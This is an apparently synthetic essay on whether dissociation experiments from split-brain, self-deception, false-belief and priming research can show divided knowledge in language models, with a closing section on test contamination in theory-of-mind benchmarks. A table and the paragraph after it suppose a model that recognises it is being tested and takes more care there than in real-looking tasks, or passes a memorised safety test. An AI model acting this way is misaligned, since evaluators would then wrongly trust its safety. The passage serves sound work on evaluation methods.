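# Validity problems in applying human dissociation experiments to language models

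## Human dissociation experiments and how a language model answers

In experimental psychology, a dissociation is a result in which two measures of what should be the same knowledge, belief or ability come apart. Someone denies having seen an object and then points to it. Psychologists and neurologists have long used such results to argue that the mind has parts, and that one part can hold information which another part lacks. Researchers now run similar experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whether a model can have knowledge that its answers do not show, or two beliefs that contradict each other. (Psychiatrists use the same word for a person's detachment from their surroundings or their own experience, which is a different subject.)

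Usually one of the two measures is direct, meaning that participants are asked openly about the thing in question, as in "did you see it?" The other is indirect and detects knowledge through its effect on some other task. The two often use different response channels, which are ways of answering that can register knowledge separately, such as speech, pointing or reaction time.

In a single dissociation, a change such as an injury impairs one ability and spares another. In a double dissociation, one change affects measure A but not B, and another affects B but not A. The textbook case comes from nineteenth-century neurology. Paul Broca's patients could understand language but had lost the ability to speak, while Carl Wernicke's patients spoke fluently but in jumbled sentences, and could not understand language. Post-mortems found damage in different parts of the brain in the two groups.

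### The hand and the voice

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves, or hemispheres, of the brain. Each hemisphere receives visual input from the opposite side of space and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people speech depends on the left hemisphere. A picture flashed to the left of where a patient is looking therefore reaches the right hemisphere, which usually cannot produce speech. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues recount in *Split-Brain* (2020) that patients in the early studies seemed unaware that anything had appeared there, yet could select the right object from an array with their left hand. One well-known patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left side, but what he said gave no sign that he knew why.

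The two measures here are the spoken report and the choice made with the left hand. The two disagreed, so the experimenters inferred that the right hemisphere had perceived the object and the left had not. Many also concluded that each hemisphere contains its own conscious agent.

The basic finding has held up in new patients. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and one whose surgeon had left a small part of it in place. They counted a patient as disconnected on a task only if performance beat chance when stimulus and response belonged to the same hemisphere and fell to chance when they belonged to different ones. TJ, a woman with a complete cut, insisted that she felt nothing when the experimenters put an object in her left hand for her to name, so they stopped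 after one trial. Numbness cannot explain her denial, because when she was blindfolded and used her thumb to show where on the same hand an experimenter had touched her, she got all 26 trials right across the two hands. When she had to show the matching spot on the opposite hand, she got 4 out of 30 right, no better than guessing. The patient whose corpus callosum was partly spared passed every task, which ties the failures to the missing connection.

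How far the split goes is less certain. According to de Haan and colleagues, every patient tested so far can report, even in words, that something appeared and where, on either side of space. A patient who said he saw "nothing" may have meant that he could not identify or name what he saw. In one case they describe, the patient's scores depended on which side the picture appeared and on whether he had to match it to another picture or to a word, but not on whether he answered by voice, with the left hand or with the right. Bekir and colleagues found no such unity of response in their patients, and suspect that apparent cases come from cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up small signals that the other produces, such as a slight movement of the eyes or face. De Haan and colleagues report a consensus that the evidence cannot settle whether a split brain contains one conscious subject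 or two.

### The voice on the tape

The second experiment concerns people with undivided brains. In *Self-deception*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) proposed that a person deceives himself only if four things are true: he holds two contradictory beliefs, he holds them at the same time, he is unaware of one of them, and he has a motive for being unaware of it. To find a case that met all four conditions, they asked sixty undergraduates to identify recorded voices. They also measured recognition covertly through skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly in response to something that matters to them. Some students misidentified voices aloud when their skin conductance indicated that they had identified them correctly. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these students held two contradictory beliefs at once and did not know it.

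To test for the motive, they ran a second experiment in which another sixty students first experienced success or failure. Those who had failed made more mistakes about their own voices, and those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's. This fits the idea that people who feel bad about themselves avoid recognising themselves.

Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, disputed the inference. Their own experiments produced almost identical results when the target was a voice other than the listener's. This is a serious problem for the original interpretation, because a listener has no obvious reason to hide a stranger's voice from himself. The disagreement between skin response and spoken answer may be real but arise only because both are imperfect measures of recognition and do not always err together. Gibbins and Douglas also offered other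 explanations for the results on motive, and argued that defenders of self-deception still bore the burden of proof. Skin conductance has not become much easier to interpret since. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, a 2026 study of deception under uncertain feedback, leaves open whether its participants were telling a partial lie or deceiving themselves first.

### The eyes and the answer

The third experiment tested what young children understand about other people's beliefs. In 1994 Wendy Clements and Josef Perner acted out a story about a mouse named Sam, whose home had two exits with a box in front of each. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. Sam believed that his cheese was in box A, but the children knew that it had moved to box B. The experimenter announced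 that Sam would soon come out to look for it, watched where the children looked, and then asked them where he would come out. Most of the young three-year-olds looked at exit A, which was correct because Sam would act on his belief, but they answered B when asked.

The measures are the direction of gaze and the spoken answer, and researchers usually infer that children understand false belief implicitly before they can use that understanding in speech. Other explanations are possible even if we take the gaze at face value, and *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl* (Priewasser, Fowles and colleagues, 2019) mentions two. The children may understand the belief explicitly but answer wrongly, either because the question demands too much processing or because its wording misleads them about what the adult wants to know.

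Later work has challenged this line of research in two distinct ways. The first concerns replication. The looking result has replicated well at around the age of three, where Priewasser and colleagues count seven successes in seven attempts. Versions without a spoken story, which seemed to show the ability at age two, have replicated poorly. When Schuwerk and colleagues repeated one with 78 children aged 25 months, they found no sign that the children expected the person to act on her false belief. About two thirds of the children in their experiments could not be usably tested, because they failed to anticipate the person's action even in the warm-up trials, where nobody had a false belief. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), a much larger collaboration, tested something simpler, whether participants' gaze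 differed depending on whether a person knew where an object was. It did for the 703 adults but not for the 521 toddlers.

The other challenge is that the looking result may be real but not measure an understanding of false belief. Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, had 81 children aged three and four watch a toy bear that came down one of two slides to fetch food. They added a condition that the earlier experiments lacked, in which the bear had not seen where the food was put first or where it was moved, and so had no belief about its location. When the bear had seen everything, 77% of the children looked first towards the box with the food, compared with 43% when it had a false belief and 51% when it was ignorant. The last two figures do not differ reliably from each other or from chance, and the two conditions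 gave similar results on five of the six measures, the exception being where the children held a sieve to catch the bear. So the children may be following a cruder rule, expecting someone who has seen a thing to act successfully and expecting nothing in particular of anyone else. If so, gaze and spoken answers did not measure the same understanding, and the disagreement between them is little evidence of a divided mind.

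### From text to answer

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program has the model assign a probability to each possible next word (or, often, word fragment) throughout a huge amount of text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and graded answers so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. After that, the numbers stay fixed in ordinary use.

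The model answers from its context, which is all the text it has at that moment: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and its own earlier answers. From this it computes a score for every word in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then usually picks the next word at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds that word to the context and repeats the calculation for the word after.

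A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. If word *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all words *j*. Suppose that at *T* = 1 there are only two possible words, "avoid" with a probability of 90% and "enjoy" with 10%. At *T* = 0.5 the probabilities become about 99% and 1%, and at *T* = 2 they become 75% and 25%. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of "avoid" approaches 100%. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question even though nothing in it has changed.

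Two conversations with the same model share its weights but, by default, nothing else. A person in the second half of an experiment remembers the first half, but a model does so only if the first half is in its context. A claim that holds for a model in one context may fail in another, so it is often useful to speak of an instance, meaning the model together with one particular context.

Besides its final answer, a model's reasoning text and internal activity can serve as evidence about it. Many current models write reasoning text, also called chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the context and so affects what follows, but it may not accurately describe the model's calculation. The internal activity consists of the long lists of numbers that the model computes in getting from the context to the next word. Researchers read these with a probe, a small classifier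 trained to detect one piece of information. For example, they might record the activity while a model processes thousands of true and false statements, train the probe to tell the two groups apart, and then apply it to a new statement. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

### A medicine and a holiday plan

Suppose a user asks a model whether a certain medicine is safe to take with alcohol. The model correctly answers that the combination is dangerous. In a second conversation, the user mentions taking the same medicine and asks for a plan for four days in wine country. The model writes an itinerary with a vineyard tasting in the afternoon and a reminder to take the tablet at breakfast.

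The two answers look like a dissociation, but at least five explanations would produce them. The question directly measures what information the model has about the medicine, and the plan measures it indirectly. If this is a dissociation, one part of the model has information about the danger that another part lacks, much as TJ's right hemisphere could feel what she denied in speech.

- There is a real split. The model carries the information about the medicine in a form that reaches its answers to questions and does not reach its plans, and this stays true over many repetitions and wordings.
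- The first answer was memorised. Warnings about alcohol appear on countless leaflets and web pages, and the model may have reproduced a familiar sentence without anything behind it that could guide a plan. In that case it knew less than it seemed to, and there was no second body of knowledge to be split off.
- The experimenter measured one channel twice. TJ answered with her voice and with her hand. The model produced text both times, by the same process, and the plan was the harder piece of writing, with more to keep track of.
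- It was chance. If the model gets the medicine wrong in one direct answer out of ten and, independently, in one plan out of ten, the two measures are equally good. A right answer followed by a bad plan will still turn up in 9% of pairs (0.9 × 0.1), so a researcher who tries a hundred medicines once each should expect about nine apparent dissociations.
- The context had changed. The second conversation did not contain the first answer, and it was full of vineyards. The two instances may each have been consistent, with the warning highly probable after a question about safety and much less so after a request for a good time.

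## What can be inferred when two measures disagree

Only one of the five explanations for the holiday plan was a real split. Experiments on people have the same problem, and psychologists have worked out in some detail what an experimenter must assume before a disagreement between two measures counts as evidence of divided knowledge. They did most of this work on vision, studying whether people can process something they do not consciously see.

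### A direct measure at zero

In a typical experiment, an arrow called the prime appears on a screen for less than a fiftieth of a second. A second arrow follows and hides it, and participants press a key as fast as they can to show which way the second arrow points. They respond faster if the prime pointed the same way and slower if it pointed the other way. This priming effect is the indirect measure, because it shows that the participant's brain registered the prime's direction. For the direct measure, participants try to say which way the prime pointed. *Measuring unconscious cognition* (Schmidt, 2008) describes an experiment in which participants did no better than chance on the direct measure over more than 3,000 trials each, although the primes still affected their reaction times.

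Researchers have traditionally concluded that these people processed the prime unconsciously. This conclusion assumes the zero-awareness criterion, the rule that awareness is zero if the direct measure is zero.

Schmidt and his colleague Dirk Vorberg showed that this rule assumes a direct measure of zero means there was no conscious information. Let the direct measure *D* and the indirect measure *I* each depend on conscious information *c* and unconscious information *u*, so that *D* = *D*(*c*, *u*) and *I* = *I*(*c*, *u*). Assume that more information never lowers either measure, though it may fail to raise it. The experimenter wants to refute the hypothesis that *c* alone drives both measures. A priming effect means that *I* is above zero, so at least one of *c* and *u* must be above zero. To conclude that *u* was above zero, the experimenter has to know that *c* was zero, and *D* = 0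 does not establish this. Schmidt compares the direct measure to an old barometer whose needle sticks until someone knocks on the case. A participant might have had a conscious glimpse of the arrow that was too faint to help her name its direction but enough to speed up a key press by a few milliseconds.

The argument works only if the direct measure, *D*, is exhaustive, meaning that it captures all conscious information. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, divide this requirement into two. *D* must draw on all the conscious information that matters (exhaustive validity), and it must register any increase in that information, however small (exhaustive reliability). They consider exhaustive reliability untenable in experiments on perception because it would require an infinitely sensitive measure.

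Validity depends more on the experimenter's choices, and even well-known studies have used invalid tests. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people whether a digit was larger or smaller than five, and found that they answered faster if a hidden digit shown just before it was on the same side of five. In the direct tests, participants judged whether a hidden digit had appeared, and whether the hidden item was a digit or a string of letters. As Schmidt points out, they never had to judge whether the hidden digit was larger or smaller than five, the information that produced the effect. A participant can also pass a direct test without the relevant awareness. For example, someone who has to tell a hidden square from a hidden diamond may learn to watch for a flicker at one spot on the screen, and answer correctly without seeing a shape.

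A person's denial that they saw a stimulus is weaker evidence that they didn't perceive it than chance performance is. In *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* (2015), Schmidt applies signal detection theory, a standard account of judgement under uncertainty, to reports of "not seen". People say "seen" when their evidence passes some criterion, so a stricter criterion produces more denials from the same perception. Suppose a participant says "seen" on 60% of the trials that contain a stimulus. If she also says it on 60% of the empty trials, she cannot tell the two apart. If she says it on only 5% of the empty trials, she can tell them apart well, and the stimuli she missed may have fallen just short of her criterion. The same problem applies to a split-brain patient who says he saw "nothing" and to a chatbot that answers "I don't know", since training can change how likely a model is to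 give this answer without changing what information it has.

### Patterns that need weaker assumptions

Schmidt and Vorberg distinguished three kinds of dissociation by what an experimenter must assume to infer a second source of information. They use "double dissociation" in a narrower sense than the one that fits Broca's and Wernicke's patients, requiring a single change to push the two measures in opposite directions. Neuropsychologists sometimes call this a crossed double dissociation.

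| Kind | Result | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dissociation | *D* is zero and *I* is above zero | *D* registers every change in conscious information, or else conscious information has no effect on *I* |
| Sensitivity dissociation | *I* is larger than *D* | Both are on the same scale, and *D* is at least as sensitive as *I* to the feature in question |
| Crossed double dissociation | One change raises one measure and lowers the other | More conscious information never lowers either measure |

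In a sensitivity dissociation, participants might name the direction of the prime correctly 55% of the time, while a statistician could infer it from their reaction times alone 65% of the time. Both figures are on the same scale, and the indirect one is larger. But a single conscious impression could produce both if key presses register it more precisely than spoken guesses do. The assumption about sensitivity is meant to rule this out.

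Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024), in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*, add the invariance dissociation, in which one measure stays constant, not necessarily at zero, while the other changes. Like the simple dissociation, it needs an exhaustive direct measure. They also object that simple dissociations depend on luck. No known procedure reliably brings a whole group down to chance, because the same display can leave one person guessing and another answering almost perfectly.

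The crossed pattern avoids these difficulties. Suppose that *c* alone drives both measures and that increasing it never lowers either. If *D* falls from one condition to the next, *c* must have fallen, so *I* cannot rise. If *I* does rise, something besides *c* must affect at least one of the measures. A second arrow experiment produced this result. With certain durations of prime and mask, participants became worse at identifying the prime (*D*) as the gap between the two arrows grew, and then better again, while the priming effect (*I*) increased throughout. This is evidence for unconscious processing even though participants could often see the primes. Some primes must be visible for the argument to work, because *D* cannot fall if it is always zero.

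Even so, it establishes only that there are at least two sources of information. Schmidt concedes that both could be conscious, and some experiments seem to have found such cases. Schmidt and Biafora describe one by Koster and colleagues (2020), who showed hidden squares and diamonds to 24 practised observers and asked them about seven aspects of what they saw. As the gap between prime and mask grew, the observers reported less often that the prime seemed to expand into the mask and, when the two shapes differed, more often that one seemed to rotate into the other. Both answers are direct reports of experience, yet they changed in opposite directions. An experimenter who had labelled one of them "conscious" and the other "unconscious" would have found a crossed double dissociation and wrongly taken it as evidence of unconscious perception.

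### One quantity, two opposite splits

The double dissociation in the wider sense, where one change affects only A and another affects only B, is a much less secure basis for inferring separate processes. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. They also objected that the usual reasoning assumes selective influence, roughly that an experimental change acts on only one process, and they thought most psychologists would reject that assumption.

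A small example shows how the mimicry works. Suppose that everything depends on one quantity *s*, which runs from 0 to 1, and that scores on two tests are

*X* = min(2*s*, 1) and *Y* = max(2*s* − 1, 0).

*X* is an easy test, on which the score rises quickly and reaches its maximum when *s* is 0.5. *Y* is a hard test, on which the score stays at zero until *s* passes 0.5. In the medicine example, *s* could be how strongly the danger influences what the model writes, *X* the proportion of direct questions it answers correctly, and *Y* the proportion of its holiday plans that take the danger into account.

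When *s* = 0.5, *X* = 1 and *Y* = 0. Distracting text lowers *s* to 0.3, which reduces *X* to 0.6 and leaves *Y* at 0. A reminder instead raises *s* from 0.5 to 0.8, which leaves *X* at 1 and raises *Y* to 0.6. The distraction affects only the answers (*X*) and the reminder affects only the plans (*Y*), which is a double dissociation by the usual definition. Both measures depend only on *s*, but a researcher might well conclude from this result that the model stores the information for answering and for planning in separate places.

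When one test is at its ceiling and the other at its floor, changing the difficulty helps but does not remove the problem. The same problem arises when the two curves are only nearly flat in the right places, because no experiment can distinguish a very small effect from none.

Two patients can each do better on a different task even if they differ only in how badly the same system is damaged. *Double Dissociation* (2010), by the philosopher Davies, explains this warning from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. Performance on task 1 might survive mild brain damage but collapse after severe damage, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. Patient A, with mild damage, might then score 95% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, while patient B, with severe damage, scores 20% and 40%. A's better task is task 1 and B's is task 2, but B scores lower than A on both. To rule out severity as the explanation,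 A must beat B on one task and B must beat A on the other. Broca's and Wernicke's patients meet that standard, since Wernicke's spoke more fluently and Broca's understood more.

### Plotting one measure against the other

Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a different pattern, called reversed association, in which the measures rise together between one pair of conditions and move in opposite directions between another pair. The easiest way to find it is state-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979. The researcher plots each condition as a point on a graph, with one measure on each axis. If a single quantity drives both measures, and each measure always responds to it in the same direction, all the points must lie on one curve that only rises or only falls.

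The three conditions in the example give the points (0.6, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.6). They lie on a path that runs along the bottom of the graph and then up its right side, so a single *s* can explain them. Suppose a fourth condition, perhaps a differently worded request, gives *X* = 0.8 and *Y* = 0.8. *X* is now lower than in the reminder condition at (1, 0.6), and *Y* is higher. If *s* raises both measures, the lower *X* means that *s* has fallen, while the higher *Y* means that it has risen. A single *s* that raises both measures therefore cannot explain all four conditions, whatever the shapes of the curves relating *s* to *X* and *Y*.

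The remaining possibility is a single quantity that raises one measure and lowers the other. Caution could be such a quantity, since a more cautious model may give more warnings and finish fewer plans. The four conditions rule out any such quantity too, because both measures rose between the distraction at (0.6, 0) and the reminder at (1, 0.6). Kadlec and van Rooij explain in *Beyond Existence* that one pair of conditions in which the measures move in opposite directions is enough to reject a single process, provided the researcher knows that every influence involved works in the same direction. If she knows only that each measure responds consistently in one direction or the other, she needs the full reversed association.

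She does need to know this, because some influences help up to a point and then do harm, and a single influence of this kind can produce any pattern of points on the graph. Kadlec and van Rooij also give a counter-example to Dunn and Kirsner's claim that a reversed association requires two independent processes. In it, one process has strength *p* and sets off a second process that reduces performance on the first task by *p*², so the score is *p* − *p*². The score is 0.16 when *p* is 0.2, 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, and 0.16 again when *p* is 0.8. If performance on a second task simply improves with *p*, the graph shows a reversed association, even though the second process depends entirely on the first. Something similar could happen if a user pasted the whole leaflet for the medicine into the conversation, since a longer leaflet contains more information about the danger but also more text to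 distract the model from it.

All of this treats the points as exact. Real measurements contain sampling error, which can push a point off the curve by chance.

### Two curves from one network

Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, tested the method on connectionist networks, whose workings they knew completely because they had built them. These programs consist of simple connected units and learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections, as today's language models do. The networks had to predict which of two signals would come next. For some networks, the third signal in every group of three was the same as the first, and for others it was the opposite. Control networks saw random sequences.

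The researchers compared networks trained at learning rates of 0.15 and 0.4, changing nothing else. The learning rate sets how far each error shifts the connections. At seven stages of training, they plotted how well the networks had learned the "same" rule against how well they had learned the "opposite" rule. They expected both rates to produce the same curve, with the faster networks moving along it more quickly. But the two rates produced separate curves in a simple recurrent network, which has two layers of adjustable connections and a loop that feeds its previous internal state back in. When the researchers removed the loop and left only one adjustable layer, the points fell on a single line that accounted for 99.4% of the variation.

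The statistical test was not ideal. Yeates and colleagues fitted a straight line and found that adding the learning rate improved the fit from 94.6% to 98.1%, but this could also happen if all the points lay on a single bent curve. They also relied on the plot, where the curves clearly separate. They explain, reasonably, that the change in learning rate affected the layers and the loop unequally, so more than one thing varied. In that sense the network had several processes, although most psychologists would call it a single system.

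Two curves are therefore a rather weak result when the subject is a language model. Current models have dozens of layers or more, each with its own adjustable connections, so some pair of tasks and some change of conditions would probably produce two curves. Such a result would show that more than one internal quantity had varied, but not that the model has two stores of knowledge, let alone that it contains two believers.

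A single curve is no easier to interpret, because several processes will produce one if the experimental change affects them all equally, as Yeates and colleagues point out. This ambiguity underlies a dispute among psychologists. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, used state-trace analysis to re-examine the kind of dissociation used to support claims of multiple processes, and concluded that a single-system account was sufficient. Ashby (2019), in *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied*, replied that their analysis provided no evidence for or against either single-system or multiple-system accounts. The method was originally meant to identify data that fit a change in a single parameter, as *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool for assessing the number of cognitive systems?* also stresses. The number of parameters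 doesn't establish the number of systems, because one system can have many parameters and two systems can change together.

### Proof or best explanation

Davies argues that neuropsychologists interpret a double dissociation by inferring the best available explanation of their evidence, as other scientists do, and that a result can favour one theory over another without proving it. He thinks critics have mostly attacked a position that nobody held, namely that a special rule leads from a double dissociation to separate parts of the mind.

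His examples include two patients with memory problems. After surgery on both sides of his brain, HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order. This fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. KF, who had suffered a severe head injury, had the opposite problem. When he heard two digits he could repeat only the first, yet his long-term learning was normal. When Shallice first heard about KF, he said such a case was theoretically impossible. It became much easier to explain once psychologists accepted a second route into long-term memory.

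How far a dissociation should move us depends on how probable it would be under each theory. Write *T*₁ for the theory that there is one route, *T*₂ for the theory that there are two, and *DD* for the double dissociation. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(*T*₂ | *DD*) / P(*T*₁ | *DD*) = [P(*DD* | *T*₂) / P(*DD* | *T*₁)] × [P(*T*₂) / P(*T*₁)].

Davies takes a value for *T*₁ from an experiment by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow (2006). They trained a single-route network to form English plurals and past tenses, then damaged 13,720 copies by removing a random 1% of the connections from each. By their strictest definition, 126 copies kept the regular verbs and lost the irregular ones, and one copy did the reverse. The chance that two randomly chosen copies would form a double dissociation is therefore 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or about 1.3 in a million.

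Nobody had made the matching calculation for a network with two routes. Suppose the probability came to 13 in a million. The double dissociation would then be ten times as probable under *T*₂ as under *T*₁, which is substantial evidence for *T*₂. But someone who had good reason to think *T*₁ twenty times as probable as *T*₂ beforehand should still think it twice as probable afterwards.

The figure of 1.3 in a million also applies only to pairs chosen at random. A researcher who searched all 13,720 copies for two that contrasted would be certain to find them. Published cases are often more like the results of such a search than a random draw, because people notice and write up striking patients. People do the same with striking chatbot conversations, so a pair of contradictory answers found after a long search is much weaker evidence than the same pair from a planned experiment.

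Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, is more sceptical. Suppose one person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. If we knew nothing about anatomy, we might conclude that people digest the two foods with separate systems, although nearly all of the machinery is the same. An even smaller difference can produce this pattern. A blister may stop one athlete from throwing the javelin but not from putting the shot, and another athlete's blister may do the reverse, although both events use the whole hand and only the pressure on the skin differs.

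In another of his examples, people normally stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit, so the two tasks use exactly the same parts. Someone who injures the right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write with it, while someone who injures a leg can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. The dissociation comes entirely from the back-up strategies. In the medicine example, a memorised warning could be a back-up that helps with the direct answer but not with the plan.

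Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general principle for discovering the structure of the mind. He and Davies both want researchers to judge each case against specific rival explanations. They differ mainly on how much weight to give a double dissociation before those explanations have been worked out, and Chater's caution seems right for language models, where so many rival explanations are plausible. Chater also points out that a single dissociation can be powerful if a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it. Some patients read familiar words well but cannot read invented ones, and this alone is evidence against certain network models of reading. KF's case was similar, because the theory of the time implied that a patient like him could not exist, whether or not anyone compared him with HM.

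## Test items the model has already read

One explanation for the holiday plan was that the model had memorised its warning about alcohol. Its two answers could then differ without any division within the model.

Most participants in human experiments have not read the test beforehand, and those who have can say so. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, used answers from 240 people to questions about a short story by Ernest Hemingway. The researchers who collected the answers excluded everyone who already knew the story, which left 227 people. Researchers cannot screen a language model this way, because its training text may well include the story, the textbooks that describe famous experiments and the papers that report their results. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contain test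 items, close copies of them or their answers.

A model may have learned a test item's wording, its published answer or what it measures, or it may detect that it is being tested. Any of these can make two measures disagree when there is no dissociation, or agree when there is one.

| What the model has picked up | How this creates a false split | How this hides a real split |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the item | It completes a famous item from memory and fails a reworded one | It completes both items from memory, so neither draws on the knowledge in question |
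| The published answer | It gives the textbook answer to the direct question, but the indirect task has no textbook answer | It gives the textbook answer on both measures |
| What the item measures | It picks flattering answers on a questionnaire, but cannot tell what a practical task is measuring | It makes both sets of answers fit the same flattering picture |
| That somebody is testing it | It takes care in an obvious test and less care in a task that looks real | It takes both for tests and takes care in each |

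Hidden splits are easy to miss because researchers have no reason to look further when two measures agree. Suppose a well-known safety test contained both the question about the medicine and the request for a holiday plan. A model that had read the test and its marking scheme could pass both parts, yet still plan a vineyard tasting for someone taking a medicine that is also unsafe with alcohol but wasn't in the test.

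### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

The experiment with Sam the mouse is a test of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) matched or beat people on many published tests of this kind. But the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the model's training data probably contained those tests.

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by having a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks. In one, Sam finds an unfamiliar bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. In another, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is at school. The assistant wrote the tasks in August 2021, and the models had learned from text collected before that September, so the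 models had almost no chance to memorise them. In the first version of the study, from February 2023, a version of GPT-3.5 solved 90% of the tasks.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied the same month with eight small changes to the stories about Sam and John. Most of the changes gave the character a way to know the truth. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" as the ending of a sentence about what Sam believed was inside. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she believed had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the cat story, the model gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, although Mark had moved it to the box.

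These answers suggest that the model had learned that someone in such stories usually looks in the wrong place, and applied this pattern where it did not fit. Ullman compares this to a machine that gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails on 213 × 261. A machine that had learned the general method would not have failed, so nobody would credit this one with 99% of an ability to multiply. He concludes that failures of this kind should outweigh a high average.

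One of Ullman's results looks like a dissociation within a single story. When the bag was transparent, the model completed the sentence about Sam's belief with "chocolate". But when the sentence said that she was delighted to have found the bag and left the model to name what she loved eating, "popcorn" was more probable, by 58% to 36%. The model could have completed the second sentence from the bag's contents alone, whatever Sam believed, so this result doesn't establish that it had knowledge the direct measure missed. The result also depended on the exact prompt. In Ullman's first version, which accidentally included an extra space, "chocolate" was more probable in the second sentence too.

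Kosinski objected that a few hand-picked failures do not show how often a model fails. He also revised his tasks, partly in response to critics and reviewers. Each task consisted of a false-belief story, three control stories in which the character knew the truth, and reversed versions of all four, with the popcorn and the chocolate swapped. To pass a task, a model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly, two for each story. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when he revised the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%, about the level that six-year-olds reach on ordinary false-belief tests.

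A model that always predicts that the character will be wrong would fail every control, so GPT-4 must have used more than that rule. The older model's fall from 60% to 20% is less informative than it looks, because the new scoring gave it many more chances to fail. If a model had a 60% chance of getting each of the four kinds of story right, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only 13% of the time (0.6⁴), even if the controls were no harder than the original. Errors on such similar stories probably cluster, which would make the expected fall smaller, but the scoring still accounts for some of the fall.

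Kosinski accepts that models have read many similar stories. He argues that a model would still need something like theory of mind to adapt a memorised solution to the controls and reversals, and that children also learn about beliefs through stories. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that models only repeat memorised answers. But a model may still have learned a more flexible pattern that works for false-belief stories and their usual controls and little else.

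### When the altered item is a harder item

A model can also fail an altered item because the change introduced a difficulty unrelated to belief. Kosinski recalls a well-known example from intelligence testing, in which poor children failed a question because they did not know what a regatta was. Similarly, GPT-3.5 may have failed the story about the transparent bag because it did not understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) investigated this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by making small changes to the story, each aimed at one possible cause of failure. Their results suggest that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

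Whether that counts as a failure of theory of mind depends on how one defines the term. Ullman chose the change because understanding that people learn by seeing is part of reasoning about their minds, although he allowed that some of the failures might come from misunderstanding the scene. On harder tests, more of the errors seem to come from something other than reasoning about beliefs. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tracked the story's events for GPT-4o and checked that the record was correct. The model then came close to human performance on two benchmarks, which suggests that it had mostly been losing track of events.

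Jones and colleagues raised a simpler objection, that Ullman had not tested his changes on people or on a larger set of stories. He had assumed that people would find the changes trivial. But *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that in a later experiment by Strachan and colleagues, people also did worse on altered stories of this kind, although models did significantly worse than people.

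This matters when researchers treat the original and altered stories as two measures of the same ability. Suppose a model's score drops from 95% on the originals to 55% on the altered stories, while people's scores drop from 95% to 80%. The altered stories are evidently harder for everyone, which could explain 15 points of the model's 40-point drop. Only the other 25 points need an explanation specific to the model, and familiarity with the originals is one of several possibilities.

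### Newer models and larger samples

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so a newer model that passes them may simply have learned them. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" a test. They compare it to a multiplication program that looks up every answer in a table. Each time somebody finds a problem the program gets wrong, the table gains an entry, so the score keeps rising even though the program never learns to multiply.

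To get round this, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories that followed the same principles as Ullman's. They tested four models that write reasoning text, including GPT-5 and a version of Claude. The models solved nearly all the stories, apart from those with transparent containers and those in which someone moved an object from the top of one container to the top of another, where anyone entering the room could see it. Three of the models scored zero on both kinds, and GPT-5 earned only half marks on the stories with transparent containers.

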